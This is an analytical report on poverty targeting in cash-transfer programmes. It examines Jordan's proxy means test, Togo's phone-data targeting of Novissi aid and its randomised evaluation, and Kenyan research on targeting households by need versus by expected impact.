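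According to Saraya News' *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر*, the Fund's director has said its budget is comfortable and can meet all the applications it receives. If this refers only to applicants who pass the ranking, it doesn't show how many more would pass with a higher cut-off.

In a 2025 national survey, only 16% of Jordanian households in the poorest tenth by wealth received social assistance, according to *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?* (Alhawarin and Selwaness, 2026). Alhawarin and Selwaness warn that the questionnaire probably missed Takaful. The survey must have missed many recipients, because it put the share of all households receiving assistance at 5%, while the Fund's own totals imply about 14%. They also found that the Fund's average payment, adjusted for inflation, fell from 118 dinars a month in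 2016 to 100 in 2025.

### Results measured with the same records

Janz and Nimeh estimated the programme's effects by comparing households just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups should be alike except that most households in the first received aid. After two years, the heads of households below the cut-off were 27 percentage points more likely to have work, and these households were 37 points more likely to have all their children in school. But their declared income per person, excluding the aid, was about a third lower, and they were less likely to own a car.

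Some families may have worked less because they could rely on the payments. Others may have avoided buying things that could make them lose their place. Janz and Nimeh suggest both explanations but could not test either.

The results also depend on the method. In a comparison of matched households that started from corrected records in September 2022, the effects on work and declared income were no longer statistically significant. The gain in enrolment also disappeared, although dropping out of school remained less common among recipients. Fund staff check recipients' information more thoroughly than other applicants', which could distort any comparison between the two groups.

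The records do not include consumption, health or life satisfaction, so Janz and Nimeh draw no conclusion about whether the programme reduced poverty. One of their outcomes is the formula's estimate of income, which was about 11% lower among recipients. Not having a car lowers that estimate, so the result may partly mean that recipients owned fewer of the things the formula counts. A family that used its aid to buy a car for work would appear better off and could lose its aid if the Fund reassessed it.

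### When the survey itself is biased

The formula's weights came from a survey, so any error in how the survey measured spending could affect every later ranking. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, tested the effect of such errors in Tanzania, where an earlier experiment had randomly assigned about 4,000 households to different ways of recording consumption. Some kept diaries, while others recalled what they had consumed. Recall tends to miss more in large households, because the person answering doesn't know what everyone else has eaten or bought.

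The researchers trained one model on the diaries and another on the recalled figures, then tested both on the same 300 households, treating the diaries as the more accurate standard. They gave each model the same budget, enough to pay one unit to each of the 118 households that were actually poor. The payment column below shows that budget divided by the number of households each model selected.

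| Training data | Poor households selected | Poor households missed | Other households selected | Payment per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries | 75 | 43 | 42 | 1.01 |
| Recall | 93 | 25 | 66 | 0.74 |

The two models classified similar shares of households correctly, at 72% and 70%. The recall model missed fewer poor households, but it selected so many in total that each payment was about a quarter smaller.

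To compare the overall effects, Dietrich and colleagues valued a payment more highly the poorer the household that received it. With z as the poverty line and y as consumption per person, the weight on each household is

(z / y)^ρ,

where ρ measures how much a society dislikes inequality. If ρ is 1, a payment to someone at half the poverty line counts twice as much as the same payment to someone on the line. If ρ is 0, all payments count equally. They then calculated how much welfare each model lost compared with giving the money only to the poor. The loss was up to 5 percentage points larger with the recall model.

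The switch to recall data increased loss most for small households, by about 8 points, compared with less than 3 for large households. Because the recalled figures understated large households' consumption, the model overestimated how strongly household size indicated poverty. A small household could then miss out on aid while a large one with the same true consumption per person received it. A programme with only recalled figures could not detect this label bias, because it would use them for both training and testing.

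In Malawi, Dietrich and colleagues found that gradient boosting classified slightly more households correctly than linear regression (81% against 80%) but caused a larger welfare loss under a fixed budget. They also found that a model trained on data from the hungry months before harvest selected too many households when they applied it to the harvest season, and small households bore more than two-thirds of the extra loss.

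Nobody has shown that Jordan's survey has the same bias. But household size matters a lot in Jordan's formula, which gives it a weight and also divides income by it. In Janz and Nimeh's sample, newly aided households had 5.6 members on average, and households that received nothing had 3.2. Much of that gap is probably justified, since large families share their income among more people. The gap also means that even a modest error related to household size could move many families across the cut-off.

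Dividing by the number of people may itself be unfair to small households, because people who live together share rent and heating. For example, a family of six with 600 dinars would have 100 each and qualify, while a couple with 240 would have 120 each and just miss out. A common adjustment for shared costs divides by the square root of household size instead, which gives the family 245 and the couple 170, making the couple the poorer household. In Tanzania, small households' losses from recall errors looked even larger with this adjustment.

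### Benefits without a ranking

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking households and introduce universal benefits, which go to everyone in a category, such as all children, people with disabilities or people above retirement age. A parent could claim child benefit with a birth certificate, without declaring income or expenses. Abdelhameed would get it for both his children even if his form showed no hardship. Paying individuals would also make people less dependent on household heads to share the money fairly.

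The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest package of child, disability and old-age benefits would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, or less than 1% of GDP, and slightly more than 2% of GDP by 2035. The Fund's monthly payments totaled about 254 million dinars in 2025, so the starting cost would be similar.

Universal benefits would spread the money more thinly. The Fund now pays each recipient about 18 dinars a month. Sharing the same total among the whole population, using the population figure behind The Jordan Times's numbers, would give each person about 2.5 dinars. Benefits limited to children, disabled people and the old would pay more per person, but much of the money would still go to families who don't need it. The World Bank supports universal protection as a long-term aim and defends targeting as a cost-effective choice for governments with little to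 spend. Human Rights Watch and the International Labour Organization reply that governments can raise more revenue or move money from elsewhere in their budgets.

Universal benefits would still use age or disability as a proxy for need. An unemployed adult with no children could be destitute and get nothing. But age is much easier to verify than income, and a disability benefit would address a cost that income figures leave out. Unless the law or the programme's rules changed, a child benefit restricted to Jordanians would still exclude the children of Jordanian women with foreign husbands.

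## Togo's use of phone data to find the poor and to judge whether aid helped

Jordan ranked applicants using existing government databases, but when the pandemic reached Togo in March 2020, its government had no register of households' living conditions, and its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth or income. The government used satellite images and phone records instead, as *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes. A randomised trial then measured how the aid money affected the people chosen, so a poverty score can be compared with changes in hunger and mental health.

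The cash programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé), began in April 2020 by paying about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, where lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The government then worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, to reach the rural poor. They had enough money to pay 29% of those who registered in the areas they chose.

### From phone records to a poverty score

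The programme first selected places, and started in the poorest 100 of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. To rank the cantons, the researchers averaged wealth estimates for the 2.4-kilometre squares in each one. A model trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries had made these estimates from satellite images. The canton averages correlated at 0.57 with average consumption by canton in a 2018–19 national survey, although that survey covered few households in each canton.

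The second step was to choose people. In September 2020, interviewers surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers who seemed to live in these areas. Measuring consumption properly means asking about more than 200 items, which is impractical by phone, so the interviewers asked about the traits in a proxy means test instead. The test used weights from the 2018–19 survey to estimate each subscriber's consumption in dollars a day.

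Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile money, without the content of any message. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), the mobile money records are still sensitive because they include balances as well as payments. The researchers turned the records into roughly 1,000 features for each subscriber, such as how many people they called, how much they used the phone at night and which cell towers they called from. They trained a gradient boosting model to predict the test score from these features, then used it to score the other subscribers.

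People qualified if their predicted consumption was under $1.25 a day and they were registered to vote in one of the 100 cantons. They signed up by dialling a free number and received the money on their phones, about $15.50 a month for women and $13 for men.

Much of the model's accuracy came from location. Location features alone had a correlation of 0.35 with the test score, compared with 0.41 for all the features together. This is partly because the proxy means test the model was predicting includes the household's prefecture, or district. The prefecture weights in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) range from +0.39 to −0.75. If these are in dollars a day, as their size suggests, the scores of two otherwise identical households could differ by $1.14 a day because of where they live.

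### Three steps from wellbeing

"Under $1.25 a day" sounds like a measurement of consumption, but it is a prediction of a prediction. Three steps separate the model's output from wellbeing:

1. The phone score predicts the proxy means test score, with a correlation of 0.41.
2. The test estimates household consumption. It accounted for 48% of the variation in log consumption nationally, but a version fitted only to rural households accounted for just 17% of the variation among them.
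3. Consumption stands in for wellbeing.

These errors compound. If the phone score contained no information about consumption beyond what the test captures, its correlation with consumption in rural areas would be about 0.41 × √0.17, or 0.17. The true correlation may be higher, because a phone model trained directly on consumption in the national survey reached 0.31 in rural areas and 0.46 across the country. Either way, the score is a weak guide to any one rural person's consumption.

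The second step also gives "hospitalization" a questionable weight. It adds 0.81 to a household's score, compared with 1.32 for having a refrigerator and 0.63 for an iron. Hospital care costs money, and better-off people are more likely to get it, so this weight may well improve the prediction of consumption. But it also makes a household with a hospital patient look much richer than an otherwise identical one without. The phone model would reproduce this error only to the extent that hospital stays correlate with some pattern of phone use.

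### Fewer errors than the alternatives

To compare the phone model with other methods, Aiken and colleagues simulated giving aid to 29% of people and counted how many of the poorest 29% each method missed. Because the two groups are the same size, the exclusion and inclusion errors are equal. The national simulation is hypothetical and covers only households with active phones.

| Method | Rural programme (poverty judged by proxy means test) | National programme (poverty judged by consumption) |
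|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

The phone model had the fewest errors of the methods available for the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people and beat a rule that put farm workers first by 6 percentage points. Nationally, the farm-worker rule did slightly better than the phone model. A proxy means test would have done better than both, but Togo had no register with the necessary data, and visiting every household during a pandemic was not realistic.

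The rural figures probably overstate the phone model's accuracy, because the researchers measured it against the same test score that the model was trained to predict. The model's ranking among the methods is more reliable. When the researchers used the test score instead of consumption as the benchmark in the national simulation, every method appeared more accurate, but the phone model did not improve much more than the others.

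The advantage of phone-based targeting over choosing recipients by area also depended on recent data. Using a model or phone records that were about 18 months old reduced the share of recipients who were poor by 10% to 14%, which would have cancelled most of that advantage.

The researchers also estimated each method's effect on social welfare. In their formula, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2, compared with twice as much under logarithmic utility. The phone model did best in the rural programme, but the researchers had to use proxy means test scores in place of consumption for that calculation, so the result assumes that the scores are right.

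### Fairness and access

Aiken and colleagues checked whether errors differed by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and differences between ethnic groups were small. Choosing recipients by area produced the largest imbalances. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) notes that the phone model's accuracy varied between regions.

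This audit compared each group's predicted poverty with its consumption, so it could not detect the bias that arises when paid care for a disability counts as consumption. It also covered only household heads with active phones. In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–19. Applicants could register with a borrowed phone if they had their own SIM card, so the gap in access was probably smaller than the gap in ownership.

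Registration kept out more people than the model did. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72% of them succeeded, after four attempts on average, so fewer than three in ten voters registered. Those who tried were somewhat poorer than average, so the process did not mainly discourage the poor. But 27% of the SIM cards used to register had not been used to call or text in the months the scores were based on, so their owners had no score.

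### What the money did

The trial included the 49,083 people who met the criteria and registered between November 2020 and January 2021. The researchers randomly assigned 27,673 to receive five monthly payments starting immediately, and 21,410 to receive the same total from June 2021. Nobody told the second group that money was coming, so they could not borrow or spend in expectation of it.

In May 2021, before the second group received anything, interviewers called 24,294 of the phone numbers without knowing which group each person was in. They obtained 9,511 usable surveys, or 39%. Response rates were almost identical in the two groups, and the researchers gave extra weight to responses from the kinds of people who were less likely to respond.

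Survey interviewers measured food security by asking how many meals people had eaten the day before and how often they had cut portions in the past week. To assess mental health, they asked how often people had recently felt nervous, hopeless or worthless. They also recorded the traits used in the proxy means test.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, except for the proxy means test, which is in dollars a day. An asterisk marks survey effects significant at the 5% level. The other columns show how well phone records predicted each outcome and what effect the researchers would have estimated from those records, using a model trained after the payments.

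| Outcome | Effect in surveys | R² before the programme | R² after the payments | Effect estimated from phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.002 | 0.143 | 0.049 | −0.001 |
| Food security | 0.064* | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072* | not measured | 0.002 | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Financial health | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
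| Financial inclusion | 0.007 | not measured | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Access to health care | 0.010 | not measured | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Work and earnings | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| All seven indices combined | 0.061* | not measured | 0.026 | 0.015 |

The payments slightly improved food security and mental health. A gain of 0.07 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The evidence for an effect on perceived status is weaker, with a p-value of 0.074 before any correction for testing several outcomes. The gains in food security and mental health came mostly from Savanes, the poor northern region where about 70% of recipients lived. Elsewhere the estimates were 0.000 for food security and 0.025 for mental health. Savanes had a curfew and a separate government payment during the trial, but the researchers could not establish why the effects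 were larger there.

These figures come from the 2023 working version. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, summarised the article published in 2025. Its summary, *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, gives the same survey effects but slightly higher phone-based estimates of 0.030 for mental health and 0.031 for access to health care. It also lists financial inclusion among the gains, but the published abstract does not, and the working version's estimate for financial inclusion, 0.007, is indistinguishable from zero.

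### Measuring a level and detecting a change

Anyone judging the programme by the proxy means test would have concluded that it did nothing. Yet the same test supplied the target for choosing recipients, and it does distinguish richer households from poorer ones. Suppose that a person's wellbeing W has a lasting part L and a temporary part S, and that a proxy P follows only the lasting part:

W = L + S

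P = L

If L and S vary equally and independently across people, P has a correlation of 0.71 with wellbeing, which would make it a very good guide to who is worst off. If aid then raises everyone's S by 5 points, wellbeing rises by 5 but P does not change. No amount of extra data would help, because P contains no information about S.

The proxy means test relies mostly on lasting traits, such as schooling, location and car ownership. Aid totaling about $70 is unlikely to change most of them, and the researchers had not expected it to. The test would also reward the wrong purchases, since buying an iron would raise a family's score by 0.63 but buying meals would not raise it at all.

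Predicting the test from phone records adds another problem. The model learns how phone use differs between richer and poorer people, but measuring the effect of aid requires a person's phone use to change when their life improves. Recipients did use their phones on slightly more days, an increase of 0.064 standard deviations, and called or texted slightly more people.

Such small changes in phone use cannot move a weak prediction very far. When R² is 0.008, as for food security, a well-calibrated model's predictions have a standard deviation of √0.008, or about 0.09, times the outcome's. The average prediction would have to shift by about 0.7 of the predictions' standard deviation to reflect the full gain of 0.064 standard deviations in the outcome. The ten simple measures of phone use that the researchers examined shifted by no more than about 0.06 standard deviations.

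A model trained before the programme did no better. It estimated effects of −0.003 on food security and −0.013 on perceived status, neither distinguishable from zero. Its only statistically significant result was a fall of less than one cent a day in the proxy means test score, which would suggest that the cash made people very slightly poorer.

Mental health is a partial exception, since the model trained after the payments estimated a gain. But the estimate was less than half the survey's and only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and the model accounted for 0.2% of the variation in mental health. The model also suggested better access to health care, which the surveys did not confirm. With nine outcomes, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

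Digital measures can detect a change if the aid alters something they record. Aiken and colleagues cite a study in which satellite images of housing showed the effects of one-off $1,000 grants in rural Kenya, which were large enough to pay for a new roof. The estimates were similar to those from surveys but noisier. In preliminary work on a cash programme in Haiti, phone-based estimates of food security were again too noisy to show an effect.

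### Why phone records missed hunger and distress

The fact that the test changes slowly explains only part of the result, because models the researchers trained directly on food security and mental health also failed, even though both outcomes had improved. The researchers considered several reasons for this failure.

One possible explanation is that people's survey answers may be inaccurate. The researchers doubt this because the surveys were accurate enough to show an effect, but averaging thousands of noisy answers can reveal an effect even when no single answer is reliable. Their other test is more convincing. They trained a model to predict who had received the money, a fact they knew without error. It scored about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the phone data contained almost no trace of the payments.

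Adding mobile money records raised the score to 0.998 because those records include the aid payments themselves, which is why the researchers had left them out of the main analysis. The records show who received money but not whether it helped them.

Another explanation is that the people in the trial were too similar. They all lived in the poorest cantons, and the programme had selected them for their low phone scores, which removed much of the variation that phone records could predict. R² for predicting the proxy means test was 0.143 in the survey before the programme, which included better-off subscribers, but only 0.049 in the trial. But food security was hard to predict in both samples, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

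Geography helps to explain the rest. The ratio of variation between cantons to variation within them was between 8 and 15 for the proxy means test, but only about 1 to 2 for the other outcomes. Cell tower data show where people live, which helps predict the test score much more than it helps predict who went hungry last week. Some of this difference is built in, because the test's formula includes the prefecture.

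Phone use may also follow lasting wealth more closely than temporary hardship, because people who can afford smartphones use more data. But earlier studies found that people's calling patterns change sharply after disasters, so the records can contain signs of short-term trouble. The researchers could not settle the question. They tried using only two weeks of records, using changes in each person's phone use, and studying Savanes alone, but none of these improved the predictions much.

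The published version, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), adds a more successful approach that combines the predictions with outcomes measured after the payments. The estimated effects were similar to those from the surveys. A common way to combine the two is to estimate the effect from predictions for everyone, then add the average error found among people who were surveyed. If the predictions show a gain of 0.005 and the surveys show that this is 0.059 too low, the corrected estimate is 0.064. With predictions this weak, nearly all the information comes from the surveys, so the phone records save little interviewing.

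A good poverty ranking also does not show whom cash would help most, a question that researchers have studied with Kenyan households. In Togo, the effects of cash on food security and mental health did not differ significantly between people above and below the median test score.

### Does the score confuse poverty with its measure?

Mussgnug argues in *AI Operationalism* that machine-learning researchers often treat a measure of poverty as if it were poverty itself. The main example is a 2015 paper by Joshua Blumenstock, who also worked on the Togo studies, and two colleagues. They used phone records to predict an index of household assets in Rwanda, but called this "predicting poverty" and did not discuss what the index leaves out.

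Mussgnug thinks carelessness alone does not explain why researchers call an asset index "poverty." They could avoid difficult debates about poverty by saying that they predict the index. Calling it "poverty" makes the work look useful to governments without anyone having to show that the index suits a particular policy. Mussgnug does not accuse researchers of planning this, or of believing that poverty is nothing more than a score. Mussgnug's evidence is that the confusion seems most common where researchers predict convenient measures that policymakers seldom use.

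Asset indices are convenient because the survey data are freely available and because phone records and satellite images predict assets better than they predict consumption. But researchers promote these methods as a source of frequent, up-to-date estimates, and Mussgnug sees a conflict between that purpose and predicting assets, which change slowly.

This criticism applies only partly to the Togo research. Aiken and colleagues named the proxy means test as their standard, reported how much of consumption it accounts for, and explained why they could not measure consumption by phone. The government had asked them to find the poorest people in the poorest places, and a measure of long-term poverty suits that aim reasonably well. It would have suited the first phase of Novissi less well, because that phase was meant for people who had lost work. Aiken and colleagues also pointed out that the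 people hit hardest by a disaster may not be the poorest.

Their wording is less careful elsewhere. They call the people with the lowest test scores the "true poor", and a reader could easily mistake the 53% error rate for the share of poor people missed, when it measures only the first of the three steps.

The trial strongly supports Mussgnug's point about slow-changing measures, since the test score did not detect real gains in food security and mental health. It gives less support to the claim that confusing poverty with its measure serves a purpose, because the same group of researchers ran the trial, measured those outcomes separately and reported that the score did not detect the gains. Describing the score more accurately would not have changed who received money in 2020, but it would have made clearer that the programme needed a different measure to judge its results.

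*Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2025) raises the concern that models which ignore the established standards of poverty measurement could lead to unfair distribution of aid. The comparison in Togo is somewhat reassuring, because choosing recipients by area or occupation would have missed more of the people with the lowest scores than using phone data. But the comparison cannot show whether a measure closer to wellbeing would have favoured different people.

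### Newer uses

The Democratic Republic of Congo has also used phone-based wealth estimates to choose recipients of emergency cash, and Nigeria has used satellite maps of poverty to choose urban areas for support. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test in Afghanistan in which phone records identified households eligible for a programme for the very poor about as well as survey-based measures did.

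A more recent experiment in Bangladesh, which also tested community rankings, removed a step from the Togo method by training the phone model directly on consumption, according to slides by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues. Interviewers spent an hour and a half with each household and recorded its consumption. The researchers also counted the 4% of households without phones as targeting errors, whereas the Togo comparison left out households without phones.

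*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to surveys from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. For each outcome, the table shows the lowest and highest correlations between predicted and recorded values among the countries with data.

| Outcome | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 | 0.57 |
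| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Phone records were almost useless for predicting income, though they predicted assets fairly well in some places. This may be because many people in these countries have irregular earnings that are hard to report in a survey. The results also confirm that people are harder to rank when their wealth is similar. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, predictions of the asset index were 20% to 70% more accurate for the whole country than for urban or rural areas alone. Most rural aid is limited to poor villages, where accuracy will probably be closer to the lower levels found within a single area.

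Each country had only one round of survey data, so the study could not test whether phone records detect changes in people's lives. It also left out people without phones. Aiken and colleagues warn that this omission matters more for cash programmes aimed at the rural poor in general than for payments that only phone users can receive.

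## Kenyan households: the poorest and those whom cash helped most

Aid programmes usually pay the people they predict to be poorest, but those people may not gain the most from the money. In Togo, the effects of cash did not differ significantly between people with higher and lower poverty scores. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in a larger set of grants in Kenya. They predicted how much each household would consume without a grant and how much a grant would raise its consumption, then asked which households a government should choose.

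### One grant of about $1,000

GiveDirectly, the charity that helped run Togo's rural programme, made the grants in Siaya County in western Kenya. Households were eligible if they had a thatched roof instead of a metal one, as 35% to 40% did. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part. Every eligible household in those villages was offered 87,000 shillings (about $1,000), paid in three instalments over eight months, with no further help afterwards. Allowing for Kenya's lower prices, the grant was worth $1,871, or three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year. Amounts below are in these price-adjusted dollars.

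Interviewers surveyed households before the grants and again 9 to 31 months after payments were due to start. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households from villages with and without grants. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.

### Predicting a gain that nobody can observe

A household either gets a grant or doesn't, so nobody can observe its own treatment effect. The researchers instead estimated the average effect for households with similar traits, using generalised random forests, a family of methods built from many decision trees. For treatment effects, the method works like this:

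1. Each tree sorts households by their traits, such as whether they own livestock. An ordinary tree looks for splits that separate households with high consumption from those with low consumption. A causal tree looks for splits that separate households with large effects from those with small ones.
2. The program grows many trees on random parts of the data. It uses some households to choose a tree's splits and others to estimate the effects, so that a chance pattern doesn't count twice.
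3. To score a household, the program finds those that most often end up in the same branch and compares the ones that got grants with the ones that did not. If the first group consumes $3,400 a year and the second $3,000, the predicted effect is $400.

An ordinary forest predicted how much each household would consume per person without a grant. Both forests used 16 traits of the kind found in a proxy means test, including household size, widowhood, land, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. The researchers scored each household with models trained on the four-fifths of the data that excluded it, and repeated the procedure 150 times with different splits.

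Simpler methods did badly here. Ordinary regression predicted an average gain of $821 for the half of households it expected to gain most, but they gained only $351. The causal forest predicted $326 for the half it expected to gain most, and they gained $405. Regression predicts consumption with and without a grant separately, then subtracts. If its prediction without a grant happens to be too low for some households, its predicted gain for them is too high, and they wrongly appear to be both the poorest and the most responsive.

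### Two groups with little overlap

The researchers compared the poorest half of households (those with the lowest predicted consumption per person) with the half predicted to gain most from a grant. Only 26% of the poorest half were also in the most-affected half. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap would have been 50%. The overlap was also 26% when they used assets to define both groups, and 45% when they used income.

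The next table shows average outcomes without a grant and the measured effects of the grants. The researchers regrouped the households for each outcome. The figures for consumption, assets and income come from an earlier version of the study, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022), and the food figures come from the published version. The food security index combines answers about skipping meals, going to bed hungry, and eating meat, fish or eggs. Higher scores mean better food security.

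| Outcome | Without a grant: poorest half | Without a grant: most-affected half | Effect: poorest half | Effect: most-affected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $503 per person | $911 per person | $247 per household | $405 per household |
| Assets | $53 per person | $336 per person | $154 per household | $188 per household |
| Income | $170 per person | $323 per person | $79 per household | $94 per household |
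| Food consumption | $346 per person | $552 per person | $73 per household | $131 per household |
| Food security index | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The most-affected half, whose households were already better off, gained 64% more consumption than the poorest half. Neither group was rich, since $911 a year is about $2.50 a day.

The evidence for a trade-off is much stronger for consumption than for assets or income. Even for consumption, where the estimated difference is about $159, the researchers' preferred 95% interval runs from −$31 to $268, which includes zero. A narrower interval, which ignores the uncertainty in forming the groups, runs from $73 to $244. A separate test ruled out an equal rise in consumption for every household, but the results for assets and income could easily have arisen if every household had gained equally.

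Household size was the strongest predictor of both poverty and gains. In the consumption analysis, the poorest half had 3.0 members on average and the half most affected by the grant had 6.0. Larger households consumed more per person even without a grant. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a household with more working-age adults can share costs and spare someone to try a riskier but more profitable business.

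The effects in the table are for whole households. Dividing them by average household size gives a gain of about $83 per person in the poorest half but only $67 in the most-affected half. Comparing household totals is still reasonable when every grant is the same size, because six gains of $67 add up to more than three gains of $83. But the result may not carry over to a programme like Jordan's, which pays larger families more.

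### Weighing need against gain

To combine the two aims, the researchers used a social welfare function that gives each person's consumption y the value

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α,

where α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, W(y) is simply y and the planner cares only about total gains. As α rises, extra money counts for less the more a person already has. If a household has n members and a grant raises its total consumption by Δ, the gain in welfare is

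n × [W(y + Δ/n) − W(y)].

The planner ranks households by this gain and pays the top half.

Suppose there is one grant and two people who live alone. Without it, Achieng would consume $500 and Beatrice $900. The grant would add $250 to Achieng's consumption or $400 to Beatrice's. The gains in welfare are:

| α | Grant to Achieng | Grant to Beatrice | Better recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 400 | Beatrice |
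| 0.0005 | 183 | 231 | Beatrice |
| 0.001 | 134 | 134 | About equal |
| 0.002 | 72 | 46 | Achieng |

The rows use the same predictions and differ only in the planner's aversion to inequality. When that aversion is above about 0.001, Achieng is the better recipient.

An earlier experiment in a Nairobi laboratory estimated α at about 0.001 from people's own choices. At that value, an extra dollar counts 1.5 times as much for someone on $503 a year as for someone on $911, the averages for the two Kenyan groups. It counts 21 times as much at 0.0075 and about 450 times as much at 0.015.

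The next table shows what share of each group the planner would choose, using consumption as the outcome.

| α | Poorest half chosen (2022) | Poorest half chosen (2025) | Most-affected half chosen (2022) | Most-affected half chosen (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 29% | 54% | 92% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 35% | 91% | 81% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 36% | 96% | 79% | 29% |

In the published version, a planner with α at 0.001 selects somewhat more households from the most-affected half than from the poorest half. The selection closely matches the poorest half only when α is very high. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting "solely on the basis of deprivation is not attractive in this setting" by standard measures of social welfare, "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive".

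The word "solely" matters because the planner in this comparison can mix the two groups. If the planner had to pay either the whole poorest half or the whole most-affected half, a modest aversion to inequality would be enough to favour the poorest. In a rough calculation from the group averages, the planner switches to the poorest at an α of about 0.0012, where an extra dollar counts 1.6 times as much for the poorer group, compared with 1.8 times if the value of money is logarithmic.

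### A stronger claim in the working paper

The 2022 version claimed that targeting by deprivation alone was generally unattractive "even when the social planner's preferences are highly redistributive". At the highest α it tested, the planner passed over 64% of the poorest half, compared with 4% in the published version. The overlap between the two groups is the same in both versions, so the change must come from the welfare calculation rather than the predictions of who is poor or who gains.

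The published figures are more believable than the working paper's. The working paper also estimated that a planner forced to choose between the two groups would favor the poorest only once α reached about 0.012. At that level, an extra dollar counts more than 130 times as much for an average member of the poorest half, which should easily outweigh a gain 1.6 times as large. The working paper therefore exaggerates the case against putting the poorest first.

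Both versions leave out effects on neighbours, which were large. An earlier analysis of the same trial estimated that each dollar of grants added about $2.50 to the local economy. If households that gain more also spend more in local shops, their neighbours may gain more too, which would strengthen the case for targeting by impact. The researchers think this is likely, but they could not reliably predict which households' grants would help others most.

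### Is a larger gain in consumption a larger gain in wellbeing?

Consumption, income and assets are all measured in money, so a model trained to find the largest effects on them has the same limits as one trained to find the poorest people. A widow who uses her grant to pay off a shopkeeper may sleep better, but the repayment itself wouldn't increase her consumption, income or assets. The final survey also asked about psychological wellbeing and health, but the targeting analysis didn't use those answers. Haushofer and colleagues acknowledge, citing Sen, that the results might differ if they had studied capabilities instead.

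Food security comes closest to a direct measure of wellbeing, and on that index the poorest half gained at least as much as the most-affected half. Haushofer and colleagues discount this result because the index behaves like a per-person measure. A large household splits the same grant among more people, so each member tends to gain less even if the grant buys more food in total. The most-affected half did have a larger average gain in total food consumption, although the interval for the difference includes zero.

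This is a fair point if the aim is to add up benefits across a household. But extra spending on food does not show how much hunger it prevented. A household that already eats enough might buy more meat, while a poorer one might stop skipping meals. The researchers found a similar pattern when they counted only basic foods such as staple grains, which suggests that snacks and restaurant meals do not explain the larger gains. They could not tell from their data how household members shared food.

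The survey also measured hours of work, which a money measure can miss. If the most-affected households had consumed more only because they worked much longer hours, their gain in wellbeing would be smaller than it looked, much as in the simulated economy where the tax planner's reward ignored labour. But hours hardly changed among people interviewed in the most-affected half, and the small increase in the poorest half was not statistically significant.

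### People with fewer opportunities

Targeting by impact can favour people who already have advantages. Widows made up 36% of the people interviewed in the poorest half but 12% in the most-affected half. Women headed 43% of households in the poorest half and 20% in the most-affected half. Haushofer and colleagues warn that paying those who gain most could deepen existing inequalities, because people who face discrimination may have fewer ways to turn a grant into higher income.

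The same could happen to disabled people. Someone who can't work longer hours or travel to a market may be unable to expand a business, however badly they need the money. Sen's objection to utilitarianism applies here too. The Kenyan study can't show how often this would happen, because its 16 traits don't include disability or health.

Cash can also have a small effect because local services are poor. *Exploring the heterogeneous impacts of Indonesia's conditional cash transfer scheme (PKH)* (2025) used causal forests to study how cash affected mothers' use of health care. Location and the supply of health care were important predictors of the effect. If the nearest clinic is too far away, a mother may use no more care after receiving cash, and a model would give her a low score. Ranking her below mothers who live near a clinic would leave her with neither the cash nor a nearby clinic.

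One response is to give some people's gains more weight. In the published study, Haushofer and colleagues estimated such weights from the Indonesian villagers' rankings, and the weight for households headed by widows was 47% to 60% higher. Applying extra weight to widows in Kenya raised the share of the poorest half that was chosen from 26% to 44% when α was 0, and from 54% to 59% when α was 0.001. But the weights reflect Indonesian villagers' priorities, and Kenyans might weigh widowhood differently.

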